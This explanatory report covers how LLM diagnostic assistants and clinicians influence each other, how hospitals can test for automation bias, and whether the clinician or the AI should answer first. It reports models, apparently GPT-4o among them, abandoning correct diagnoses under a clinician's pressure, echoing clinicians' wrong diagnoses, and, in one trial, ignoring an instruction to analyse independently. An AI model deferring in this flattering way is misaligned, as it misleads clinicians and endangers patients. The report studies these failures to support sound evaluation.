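Models also differ in whether a clinician's reasons make them more or less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned it in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis and in 16.5% when the clinician only asserted one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, at 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. The researchers suggest that it may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement, but they didn't test this. A resident who confidently asserts a wrong diagnosis without giving reasons could therefore do more harm with one assistant than with another.

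Of the 21 configurations, 20 were more likely to follow a plausible wrong diagnosis than a weak one. The weakest diagnoses were ones an inexperienced clinician might consider but an expert wouldn't. Even with these, GPT-4o gave up a correct answer in 78.5% of runs.

The corrigibility figures measure only how GPT-5 responds when a clinician asks it to promote a diagnosis it had already listed but ranked lower. They don't show how it would respond to a diagnosis it had missed. In the steering test, GPT-5 with high reasoning listed the right diagnosis in 96.8% of answers after expert input, so it isn't generally closed to clinicians' ideas.

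### How well the test represents inexperienced clinicians

A fifth-year medical student, not an inexperienced clinician, wrote the flawed input in the main test, and a clinician with at least five years' experience checked that a novice might plausibly suggest each step. Real novices' input would probably be messier. They might put one wrong diagnosis first and leave out most of the alternatives that the flawed lists kept. They would also write the case description, leaving gaps where they didn't know what to ask. But they would propose fewer dangerous steps. The echo rates measure what happens after a clinician proposes something harmful, not how often clinicians do so.

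The cases are also unusual. Of the 61, 15 are in infectious diseases and one is in emergency medicine. The journal chooses cases for their difficulty, so they may exaggerate how often a model's confidence is low enough for an opinion to change its answer.

#### Submissions from real clinicians

Lopez and colleagues also ran a smaller test with real clinicians' answers. *From Tool to Teammate*, the randomized trial of clinicians working with AI, had collected 92 differential diagnoses and plans from 28 clinicians on six vignettes. In 25 of these, the clinician had missed both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. The researchers gave each of the 25 to GPT-4o, unedited, 20 times.

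| Vignette | Submissions that missed the diagnosis | Right diagnosis on GPT-4o's list, alone | After the clinician's submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 15 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 8 of 12 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 4 of 12 | 100% | 77.5% |
| 5 | 2 of 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 9 of 14 | 90.0% | 2.2% |

Nobody missed the diagnosis in vignette 3. Across all 500 runs, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 96.4% to 61.2%. This drop was larger than the one caused by the invented input, but about nine-tenths of it came from vignette 6. Most clinicians missed that diagnosis and GPT-4o on its own almost always found it, so this was a case where a correct second opinion would have been most useful. Most clinicians also missed the diagnosis in vignette 2, but their input did not affect GPT-4o's answers there.

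Six vignettes are too few to explain the difference, but they show that an average over cases poorly predicts the result in a particular case, and that real mistakes can mislead a model at least as badly as constructed ones. The researchers tested only GPT-4o this way because it was already close to perfect on these vignettes, leaving a better model little room to improve.

#### Copying the right answer

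Part of the 20.4-point gain from expert reasoning comes from copying. The expert's list contained the right diagnosis, so a program that pasted the list into its answer would have scored 100%. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning, and that no design that shows the model the right answer can fully do so. GPT-4o appears to have copied, since it adopted helpful and harmful items alike. GPT-5 with high reasoning gained 14.3 points from expert reasoning and lost only 1.7 from flawed reasoning, which suggests that it evaluated what it read.

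The same problem affects a more optimistic result. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* summarises work in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2025) by Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues, who tested five models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, on 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. They then gave the models differential diagnoses that resident physicians had written without AI. Pooled lists from several residents made the models more likely to include the right diagnosis and to rank it first. A single physician's list sometimes helped a model and sometimes made it worse.

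Both findings fit what Lopez and colleagues saw. A pooled list is much more likely than a single resident's list to contain the right diagnosis. If each of five residents names it 40% of the time, and they err independently, at least one will name it in 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% of cases. Some of the improvement that Lam and colleagues observed could therefore come from the models finding the answer in the input. Picking it out from everything else the residents had written is still a useful ability, but a resident working alone at night has only one list to give the model, so the improvement may be smaller.

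Researchers can also combine clinicians' opinions with a model's without showing the model what the clinicians think. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a study by Zöller, Berger and colleagues that merged diagnoses from physicians and LLMs on more than 2,000 vignettes and found that mixed groups were the most accurate. The physicians and LLMs couldn't influence each other because they answered without seeing each other's diagnoses.

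#### Cases the models may have seen before

The journal published some of the cases before the models' training text ends, so that text may have included the correct diagnoses. A model trained on a case might keep the right diagnosis whatever the clinician writes, so Lopez and colleagues warn that their results may understate the problem. They compared older and newer cases and concluded that none of the models did significantly better on the older ones.

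The supplementary figures are less reassuring. Flawed reasoning made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on cases from before the cutoff (74.8% without it, 75.8% with it), but on later cases accuracy fell from 66.0% to 58.5%. The supplement marks the gap between older and newer cases after flawed reasoning as significant in all four Sonnet 4.5 configurations, which contradicts the paper's text. Across the 17 configurations with cases on both sides of the cutoff, flawed reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on older cases and 5.6 on newer ones.

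The two groups contain different cases, with as few as 18 in one group, so the newer cases may have been easier to get wrong. But if the gap exists because models remember the older cases, the newer ones better indicate how a model will handle a patient nobody has written about. Even Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning, which lost nothing overall, lost 1.8 points on the newer cases.

### Newer models and other tests

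Lopez and colleagues ran their models in December 2025 and January 2026, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of their test on newer models. The closest evidence concerns patients rather than clinicians. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a patient's close-but-wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations, against an average of 32.1% for all nine models. Newer models from the large developers seem to resist wrong diagnoses better, although the nine included some small open models that would make the average worse.

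In the same experiment, a patient who expressed mild doubt without suggesting a diagnosis changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who argued for a particular one. Asking "Are you sure?" may be enough to change a correct answer, but Lopez and colleagues didn't test that question.

Testing with a mistaken patient is no substitute for testing with a mistaken clinician, however. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,035 diagnostic cases and then suggested the same wrong diagnosis, attributing it either to experienced clinicians or to medically untrained neighbours. Every model's final accuracy was lower when the suggestion came from clinicians, by 4.6 to 38.2 points. To check that the wording wasn't responsible, they repeated the test on GPT-5-mini and changed only the description of the source. Final accuracy was 64.9% after the clinicians'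 suggestion and 71.8% after the neighbours'.

This matters for a hospital because its assistant treats its users as clinicians, so a reassuring result from a test with patients may not apply. Fang and colleagues used mostly small models. Their clinicians were experienced, so a suggestion from a self-described trainee might have less effect. When the researchers described a panel of five clinicians, accuracy rose with the number who supported the right diagnosis, even when the majority view stayed the same.

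Medical training does not reliably make a model either harder or easier to sway. MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma tuned for medicine, changed its leading diagnosis under pressure from patients in 48.3% of conversations, compared with 79.2% for the ordinary version. But on one set of examination cases in *ROUNDS*, the larger MedGemma model scored 25.7% when given suggestions from clinicians and 60.3% when the same suggestions came from neighbours.

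A model can also object to a mistake and then help the user act on it. *MedRedFlag* (2026) examined patients' questions containing false assumptions. Physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had corrected the assumption. In three of them, the correction took up 5% of the text or less, and the rest of the text answered the question as asked. An assistant that writes "consider dissection" and then gives a dose for the blood thinner has failed the test, despite the caveat.

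### Running the test in a hospital

A hospital can run a smaller version of the test on its own assistant. Sixty cases are enough to reveal a serious problem. They should come from the hospital's own records and date from after the model's knowledge cutoff, with each diagnosis confirmed by a scan, operation or laboratory result. Dangerous conditions that resemble common ones should be overrepresented. As in the original test, each case should stop before the first clinician's opinion.

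The wrong opinions should come from trainees. The hospital gives them the cases and collects the diagnoses and plans they would have entered. In the trial that supplied Lopez and colleagues with real submissions, 25 of 92 submissions missed both the diagnosis and the steps that would have led to it. At that rate, the hospital would need about 220 submissions to get 60 usable mistakes. If every trainee gets a case right, a senior doctor can write a wrong opinion for it.

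The assistant then answers each case three times, once with the findings alone, once with a correct opinion added and once with a wrong one. Afterwards, the tester disputes its leading diagnosis, arguing for the right diagnosis if the assistant was wrong and for a wrong one if it was right. A separate run in which the tester disagrees without giving an argument takes little extra effort. The tester has to run every test through the live system, with the same model version, instructions and description of the user, because each of these can change the result.

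Ten runs per case and condition are usually enough. More runs of the same case add little because their results tend to be alike, so it is better to add more cases. Statisticians allow for this similarity by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per case and r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.8, ten runs of 60 cases are equivalent to 600 / 8.2 = 73 independent answers, and 20 runs are equivalent to 1,200 / 16.2 = 74. However, cases with a potentially fatal plan merit extra runs, because a dangerous step that the assistant repeats 5% of the time has a 40% chance of appearing in ten runs and a 64% chance in 20.

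An LLM can score the answers, but clinicians should check a sample from every condition without knowing which condition each answer came from. In *ROUNDS*, human raters confirmed only 68.7% of the matches that the scoring model had accepted. The clinicians should judge what the assistant recommends, and two of them should rate the severity of any harmful step.

Lopez and colleagues set no pass mark. The hospital has to choose one, and should do so before seeing the results. A reasonable starting point would be:

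- The wrong opinion reduces the share of answers with the right diagnosis by no more than 5 points on average.
- No dangerous diagnosis goes from appearing in most runs to appearing in fewer than half.
- The assistant endorses no potentially fatal step that it didn't also propose alone.
- In disputes, it finishes with the right diagnosis more often than an assistant that always gives way or one that never does.

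Suppose that the wrong opinion makes no difference in 48 of the 60 cases. In eight cases the right diagnosis disappears from five of the ten runs, in two it disappears from all ten, and in two it appears in five more runs than before. The average loss is

(8 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 − 2 × 0.5) / 60 = 5 / 60 = 8.3 points

The assistant fails the 5-point limit. The standard deviation of the change across cases is 26 points, so the standard error is 26 / √60 = 3.4, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 15 points. Sixty cases are too few to distinguish a loss of 5 points from one of 8. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either side of the average would take nearly 300 cases. The two cases in which the assistant lost the diagnosis in every run are more informative than the average. Clinicians can read those answers to see what went wrong, and if either case involves a dissection or something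 equally dangerous, the assistant also fails the rule on dangerous diagnoses.

For the disputes, suppose the assistant starts out right in 40 cases and keeps its answer in 34, a resilience of 85%. It starts out wrong in the other 20 and corrects 12, a corrigibility of 60%. If the hospital's trainees are right in 30% of their disputes with it, the assistant finishes with the right diagnosis in

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 85% = 77.5%

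of them. One that never changed its mind would manage 70% and one that always gave way 30%, so it passes. For consultants who are right in 80% of disputes, the same assistant would reach 65%, less than the 80% it would get by always giving way.

The rule on fatal steps is the hardest to verify. Even if none of the 60 cases produces a fatal step, the upper end of the 95% range for the true rate is roughly 3 / 60, or one case in 20.

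## Testing whether inexperienced clinicians catch wrong advice

Sixty test cases can't rule out a fatal recommendation, so a hospital has to assume that its assistant will occasionally make one and that the clinician will have to notice it. The hospital can also test whether trainees notice such errors, by giving them cases with advice it knows to be wrong and recording what they do.

### Measuring reliance

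Overreliance is following the assistant when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. A test has to measure them separately, because how often people follow advice is a poor measure of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a user answering three yes-or-no questions, two of which the AI gets right. She follows the AI twice and overrules it once. She gets all three right if she overrules the AI's wrong answer, but only one right if she overrules a correct one.

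In the usual method, the clinician records a diagnosis from the findings alone, reads the advice, and then records a final diagnosis. The tester knows the correct diagnosis and has planted errors in some of the advice. Clinicians rely on the advice too much if they switch from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after reading wrong advice, and too little if they start with a wrong diagnosis and don't accept correct advice. When the first diagnosis and the advice agree, the case shows neither, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can tell whether the clinician relied on the AI or kept their own opinion.

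*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts any acceptance of incorrect advice as overreliance. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) counts acceptance as overreliance only when the user would have done better alone. The narrower definition is more useful here because it isolates the errors the assistant adds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten trainees each diagnose ten cases, and that the advice is wrong in two of the ten. That gives 100 answers:

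| First answer | Advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 8 |

The number of right answers rose from 60 before the advice to 74 after it, but among the 20 answers with wrong advice, it fell from 12 to 6. Overreliance, the share of initially right answers that became wrong after wrong advice, is 6 out of 12, or 50%. Underreliance, the share of initially wrong answers that stayed wrong despite right advice, is 12 out of 32, or 37.5%.

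The assistant led trainees to correct 20 wrong diagnoses and to change six correct ones to wrong ones. If all errors did equal harm, patients would be better off overall. They would be worse off if, on average, each new error did more than about 3.3 times (20 / 6) as much harm as each correction prevented. That could easily happen if the six were dissections and most of the 20 were minor conditions.

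This scoring misses echoing, where the assistant repeats the trainee's own wrong diagnosis. The first answer, the advice and the final answer are then all the same, so the case counts towards neither rate. But the trainee may become more confident and so decide not to order the scan that would reveal the mistake. The test should therefore record confidence and planned next steps both before and after the advice. A hospital could also include a few cases in which the advice is just the trainee's first answer, rewritten in the assistant's style. Any rise in confidence in these cases is unjustified, because the advice contains no new information.

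### Two experiments with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps determine what happens to the patient next. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting categories, but the researchers had simulated it. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

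| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups performed almost the same when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its staff only with good advice would conclude that its juniors read mammograms as well as its seniors. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years in the job, yet they still got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong.

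We can't tell how much of the 60-point drop for inexperienced readers came from wrong advice because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers didn't compare these results with reading without AI. If the inexperienced readers would have rated half of those 12 mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 points, and the right suggestions account for the rest of the drop. The result for very experienced readers is also based on five people.

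Inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than the others to follow suggestions that were too high, which leads to unnecessary follow-up. Missed cancers are more worrying. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also spent less time looking at the cancers.

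A trial with an LLM is closer to the problem than one that involves reading an image for a few seconds, because physicians have to work through a differential diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

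Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% on a measure that covered the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the next steps. Those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted difference was 18.3 points for the leading diagnosis alone.

An average over six vignettes dilutes an effect that should appear in only three. If physicians in both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the vignettes with errors was about 28 points. And since roughly 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician, the loss among those who read the flawed advice could have been larger still. (It could also have been smaller if meeting one error made them distrust the good advice in the next vignette.)

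This trial shows that physicians do worse with wrong ChatGPT recommendations than with right ones, even after training. Like the mammography experiment, it had no group without advice, so it can't show how much worse physicians do with wrong recommendations than with none.

### Would a human colleague do the same damage?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that results like these show the ordinary effect of wrong information. The same bad advice from a colleague would also lower a doctor's score, so a special bias towards machines may not be needed to explain the lower scores.

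In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and diagnostic advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant got accurate advice on six cases and inaccurate advice on two.

Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy substantially, and whether it was labelled as AI advice made no significant difference. This supports the objection, and it also means that physicians deferred to supposed software about as much as to a specialist. The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, but they still followed it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a test with planted errors.

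But the experiment changed only the label, so it can't show whether a page of fluent reasons from an LLM would do more to persuade a trainee of a wrong diagnosis than a colleague saying "looks muscular to me". A better comparison would use vignettes like those in Qazi's trial and give one group a wrong diagnosis through ChatGPT, another group the same diagnosis from a colleague speaking normally, and a third group no advice.

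The objection changes the explanation for the errors more than it changes the hospital's risk. Even if wrong advice does the same damage whoever gives it, clinicians may receive far more advice from an assistant than from colleagues. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians typically look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, whereas software can offer an opinion on every case, and before they have formed their own.

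### Whether experience protects

The mammography results suggest that experience helps a good deal, but the results of Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment are less clear. The experiment compared radiologists with physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who review X-rays often but have less training in reading them. Of these non-radiologists, 41.7% misdiagnosed both cases that came with inaccurate advice, compared with 27.5% of the radiologists. Another 17.3% of the non-radiologists and 28.3% of the radiologists got both right. Everyone else got one right, so the non-radiologists were correct in about 38% of the cases with wrong advice and the radiologists in about 50%.

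That gap may reflect differences in knowledge rather than gullibility. Radiologists also did better than the others when the advice was accurate, and their performance dropped about as much as the others' when it was inaccurate. Within each group, none of the measured characteristics significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice, although radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate overall.

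The researchers call physicians who got both cases wrong "susceptible", but two cases are too few to show who is susceptible. If every non-radiologist had the same 62% chance of being misled on each case, 38% (0.62²) would be misled twice by chance, close to the 41.7% observed. A hospital that used two planted errors to decide which trainees needed supervision would be choosing them mostly by chance.

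In another mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, readers were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and wrong 72% of the time when it was incorrect. Error rates didn't differ significantly with experience, measured by how often or how recently readers had done the work, but this was a pilot and could have missed a moderate difference. Axis Imaging News reports that researchers at Harvard, MIT and Stanford also found that AI affected individual radiologists differently, in ways they could not yet fully explain.

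Junior clinicians may also gain as much as senior ones when the advice is good. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnose 40 rare diseases, read an LLM's suggestions, and diagnose the same cases again.

| | Alone | After reading the suggestions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 intermediate physicians | 42.2% | 68.8% | 26.6 points |
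| 15 senior physicians | 58.7% | 83.3% | 24.7 points |

The difference in benefit between the groups was not statistically significant (P = .10). The model's leading diagnosis was right in 36 of the 40 cases, so copying it every time would have scored 90%. The senior physicians closed 79% of the gap between their own score and the model's, and the intermediate physicians closed 56%. In that sense the senior physicians used the advice better, even though they gained fewer points.

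Some of the gain may have come from seeing the cases twice in one day. The researchers also left out junior physicians. The model gave only four wrong answers, so the experiment provided very little evidence about overreliance.

### The cost of ignoring good advice

Those intermediate physicians lost more by rejecting correct suggestions than they could have lost by accepting wrong ones. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 participants, including radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees, to look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each participant reviewed every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with an annotated prediction. Here too, rejecting correct advice hurt performance more than accepting incorrect advice. These rejections tended to happen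 when participants were very uncertain.

This design separates the benefit of right advice from the harm of wrong advice better than the mammography experiment does, because the same people read the same scans without help. The participants' mean age was 28.5, which also makes the study more relevant to trainees than most of this research.

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), combined six simulations in which more than 300 clinicians read heart tracings, knee scans, spinal X-rays and endoscopy videos. The clinicians recorded a diagnosis and their confidence before and after seeing the AI's advice. They were about twice as likely to keep their first diagnosis as to change it when they were wrong and the AI was right, and more than four times as likely when they were right and the AI was wrong. Their accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points in the pooled results,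 although the abstract gives 2.

Cabitza and colleagues also report an "appropriate reliance" score of 28%. When the clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician's confidence rises, so a doctor who was already certain would lower the score. The score therefore doesn't mean that clinicians misused the advice in nearly three-quarters of cases.

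Underreliance may also partly explain why GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians with access to it in the trial that Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*.

These results don't show that echoing is harmless, because Cabitza's method, like most tests of reliance, detects a change of diagnosis only when the AI disagrees with the clinician, and an assistant that echoes clinicians agrees with them. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, found that 50.8% trusted their AI when it agreed with them and 3.1% when it didn't. An economics paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), reports that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and also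 failed to allow for the overlap between the two. So the same clinician could dismiss a correct warning about dissection in one case and take an echo of "heart attack" as confirmation in another.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats overreliance as more harmful than underreliance, because acting on a wrong answer can lead to a wrong dose, while being conservative is usually safe. This argument is persuasive for drug doses but less persuasive for diagnoses, because rejecting the assistant's advice can be the less cautious choice, as when a resident ignores its suggestion of dissection and treats the patient for a strained muscle.

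### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement may come from how often the advice was wrong. The ten trainees in the invented example show how. Keep their abilities and habits fixed (60% right on their own, 50% overreliance, 37.5% underreliance) and change only the share of wrong advice to match the real experiments:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Right answers abandoned, per 100 | Corrections missed, per 100 |
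|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in Li and colleagues | 3 | 13.5 |
| 20%, as in most of Cabitza and colleagues' simulations | 6 | 12 |
| 30%, as in Dratsch and colleagues' main set | 9 | 10.5 |
| 50%, as in Qazi and colleagues' flawed-advice group | 15 | 7.5 |

The same people appear too stubborn in the first row and too trusting in the last. Underreliance and overreliance cause equal losses when a third of the advice is wrong. If an assistant is right nine times in ten, underreliance will usually cause more losses, even among users who accept half of its errors. Those errors still matter, because the three abandoned diagnoses could be the dangerous ones.

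When the clinicians saw the AI's advice probably explains some of the remaining difference between the two studies. Cabitza's clinicians committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, which could make anyone slower to switch in either direction, whereas Gaube's physicians saw the X-ray and the advice together.

"Experience" also varies in meaning across these experiments, from years in practice to rank to training in the specific task. Only the last is close to experience with the kind of case at hand. Clinicians who know more are better able to recognise bad advice, but they aren't necessarily more willing to overrule it. A study could separate the two by counting how many novices and how many specialists abandon the same correct first answer after seeing wrong advice.

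None of the experiments described here varies clinicians' experience, the correctness of the advice and its timing together. Such an experiment would randomly assign clinicians at several levels of experience to right advice, wrong advice or none on the same cases, with any advice given before or after they made their own diagnosis. If wrong advice reduced novices' accuracy more than specialists', with the same error rate and timing for both groups, experience would be protecting the specialists. If that gap disappeared when comparing novices and specialists who had made the same initial diagnoses, a difference in knowledge would explain it.

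### Running the test on trainees

A hospital needs a more modest test, with the people who will use its assistant. The best source of wrong advice is the assistant's own output from the earlier tests, since it contains errors the assistant actually makes. The examples should include lists of diagnoses that leave out the dangerous one and plans that contain a harmful step. If there are too few, the tester can tell a model to argue for a wrong answer. Hunter and colleagues did this with GPT-4o Mini, which then attributed a widely split second heart sound to a narrowed aortic valve, when the correct answer was a hole between the upper chambers of the heart.

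Each trainee should also get some cases without advice, chosen at random for each trainee, so that every case is answered both by trainees who saw advice and by trainees who didn't. This provides the comparison that the Dratsch and Qazi studies lacked. It is also useful to check whether recording a first answer changes how trainees respond to the advice.

A study needs more answers than it might seem, because an answer can reveal overreliance only if the trainee starts out right and then sees wrong advice. In the invented example, 12 of 100 answers met that condition. Six switches out of 12 is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 75%. Narrowing that to 10 points either side takes nearly 100 such answers, or about 800 in total. Forty trainees with 20 cases each would provide them, but somewhat more would be safer because answers from the same trainee or on the same case tend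 to be alike.

Including more wrong advice would save time but could distort the results, because trainees who find that half of the advice is wrong will start checking all of it. Errors may be rare in real use, and AHRQ warns that people become less vigilant when a system seldom fails. A better test would limit wrong advice to one or two cases in ten and attach it to cases that most trainees can diagnose unaided, so that more of the answers can reveal overreliance.

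Hunter and colleagues propose "reliance drills", which plant errors in the assistant that people use at work. Someone passes by spotting and rejecting the error. A trainee who rejects everything would pass every time, so a drill also has to score how trainees respond to correct advice. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that a drill could mislead a doctor during an emergency, and suggest using a dedicated testing environment when that risk is too great. That is the sensible choice for trainees who may not catch the error. Whoever runs the test should go through the planted errors with each trainee immediately afterwards, or some will go back to the ward believing the false advice.

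## Deciding whether the clinician or the assistant goes first

A hospital can ask clinicians for a diagnosis before showing them the assistant's advice, both in everyday work and when testing how much they rely on the assistant. It then has to decide whether to give the assistant that diagnosis and when to show the clinician the assistant's own.

| Order of work | What the assistant has when it answers | What the clinician has seen before answering | Who can anchor on whom |
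|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant first | The findings | The assistant's list | The clinician on the assistant |
| Clinician first, answer shared | The findings and the clinician's answer | Nothing from the assistant | The assistant on the clinician, who may then take the echo as confirmation |
| Both sealed, then compared | The findings | Nothing from the assistant | Neither, until the comparison |
| Suggestions during the consultation | The conversation so far | Suggestions as they appear | Each on the other |

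The table is about opinions. No order of work will restore a finding that a resident left out.

### The trial of two orders

In late 2023, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes, 25 with access to GPT-4 and 25 with only conventional resources. Those with access could consult the model whenever and however they chose. They scored 2 points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), and the result for residents alone was similar. GPT-4 scored much higher on its own. Sánchez lists possible reasons why access to it didn't help physicians more, none of which the trial tested: they prompted it poorly, anchored on their first list of diagnoses, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted that list.

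In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same six vignettes and scoring scheme but set whether the physician or the assistant went first. They recruited 70 American physicians, 39 of them residents, nearly all in internal medicine. The assistant was GPT-4 with long written instructions and no extra training.

The assistant went first for 27 of the physicians, who pasted in the vignette, read its five diagnoses and seven next steps, and then wrote their own answers. The other 43 first wrote their answers using resources such as UpToDate and Google, then pasted them into the assistant along with the vignette. After reading its analysis, they kept or revised their answers. In both orders, the assistant could also produce a synthesis, a table that compared the two sets of diagnoses and criticised each one.

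| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinician first, then the assistant | 82% |
| Assistant first, then the clinician | 85% |
| Assistant alone | 87% in the results, 90% in the abstract |

(The paper's discussion gives a median of 89.5% for the assistant alone, which may explain the figure in the abstract.)

Both orders, clinician first and assistant first, led to better results than conventional resources. The two orders differed by 3 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10, so it doesn't show which order is better overall.

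The difference was clearer for the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the answer that would affect a patient, where the assistant-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons, and the test appears to treat each physician's cases as unrelated, which would make the interval too narrow.

The 75% is what the 43 physicians who went first scored before seeing the assistant's analysis, not the score of a separate control group. Some of their improvement to 82% may therefore come from taking a second look at the case rather than from the AI. After they read the analysis, their answers on the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12.

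A bigger problem for a hospital choosing between the orders is that the trial can't show which one does less damage when the assistant is wrong, because Everett and colleagues planted no errors. The assistant was usually right, and a physician who copied it word for word would have scored about 87%, so anchoring on it was a good strategy in this trial.

#### What the assistant did with the clinician's answer

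The assistant was instructed to finish its own analysis before considering anything the physician had written. The facilitator noticed from the transcripts that it didn't seem to do this, and the researchers checked a random sample of 58 cases, 29 from each order.

When the clinician had gone first, the assistant's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the assistant had gone first, the figure was 3%. Physicians in that group had written nothing yet, so the researchers compared the assistant's lists with the other group's diagnoses for the same vignettes. Next steps overlapped completely in 52% of cases when the clinician had gone first and 24% when the assistant had.

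The 48% and 3% are 14 and 1 of 29 cases. If the sample is typical, about 13 of the 14 complete matches occurred only because the assistant had received the clinician's list first. The sample covers just two of the six vignettes, but a larger rerun gave a similar result. When Lopez and colleagues gave submissions from this trial to GPT-4o, the share of its answers containing at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. In the same researchers' main test, newer models with more reasoning were less easily steered.

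Nearly all the physicians who went first (97%) said the assistant's recommendations had increased their confidence in their differential diagnosis, although for many of them those recommendations repeated the list they had already written.

### When junior specialists go first

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of working with PULSE, an LLM tuned for medicine that also searches the research literature. Clinicians used it on 82 difficult cases in endocrinology, the specialty that treats hormone disorders. In what the paper calls serial collaboration, five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then read PULSE's output and revised their answers. In concurrent collaboration, three other junior specialists and three residents had the output beside the case from the start.

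PULSE worked from the case alone, so it had no opportunity to copy the five physicians who went first. Its leading diagnosis was right in 47 cases and wrong in 35. The paper reports the physicians' results as percentages, which convert to these ranges:

| Number of cases in which the physician's leading diagnosis was right | Serial (5 physicians) | Concurrent (6 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| All 82 cases | 39 to 46 | 37 to 51 |
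| The 47 where PULSE was right | 37 to 43 | 27 to 41 |
| The 35 where PULSE was wrong | 0 to 3 | 3 to 14 |

Overall accuracy was similar in both orders. Perhaps surprisingly, physicians who committed to their own diagnosis first ended up closer to PULSE than those who saw its advice first. When it was wrong, they were almost always wrong too. Huang and colleagues suggest that physicians are strongly drawn to agree with advice that arrives after their first diagnosis. The request to revise may also have played a part, since it hints that the first answer needs revising. The study had only 11 physicians, with different ones in each order, so differences in ability could explain some of the gap.

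By contrast, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* reports that clinicians in the AMIE study tended to stick to the list they had made without help, and suggests that asking for two answers in sequence might have made this worse. The difference may be due to how much the clinicians knew. Junior specialists without PULSE got only 34.6% of their cases right, so they had little reason to defend a first guess about a rare hormone disorder.

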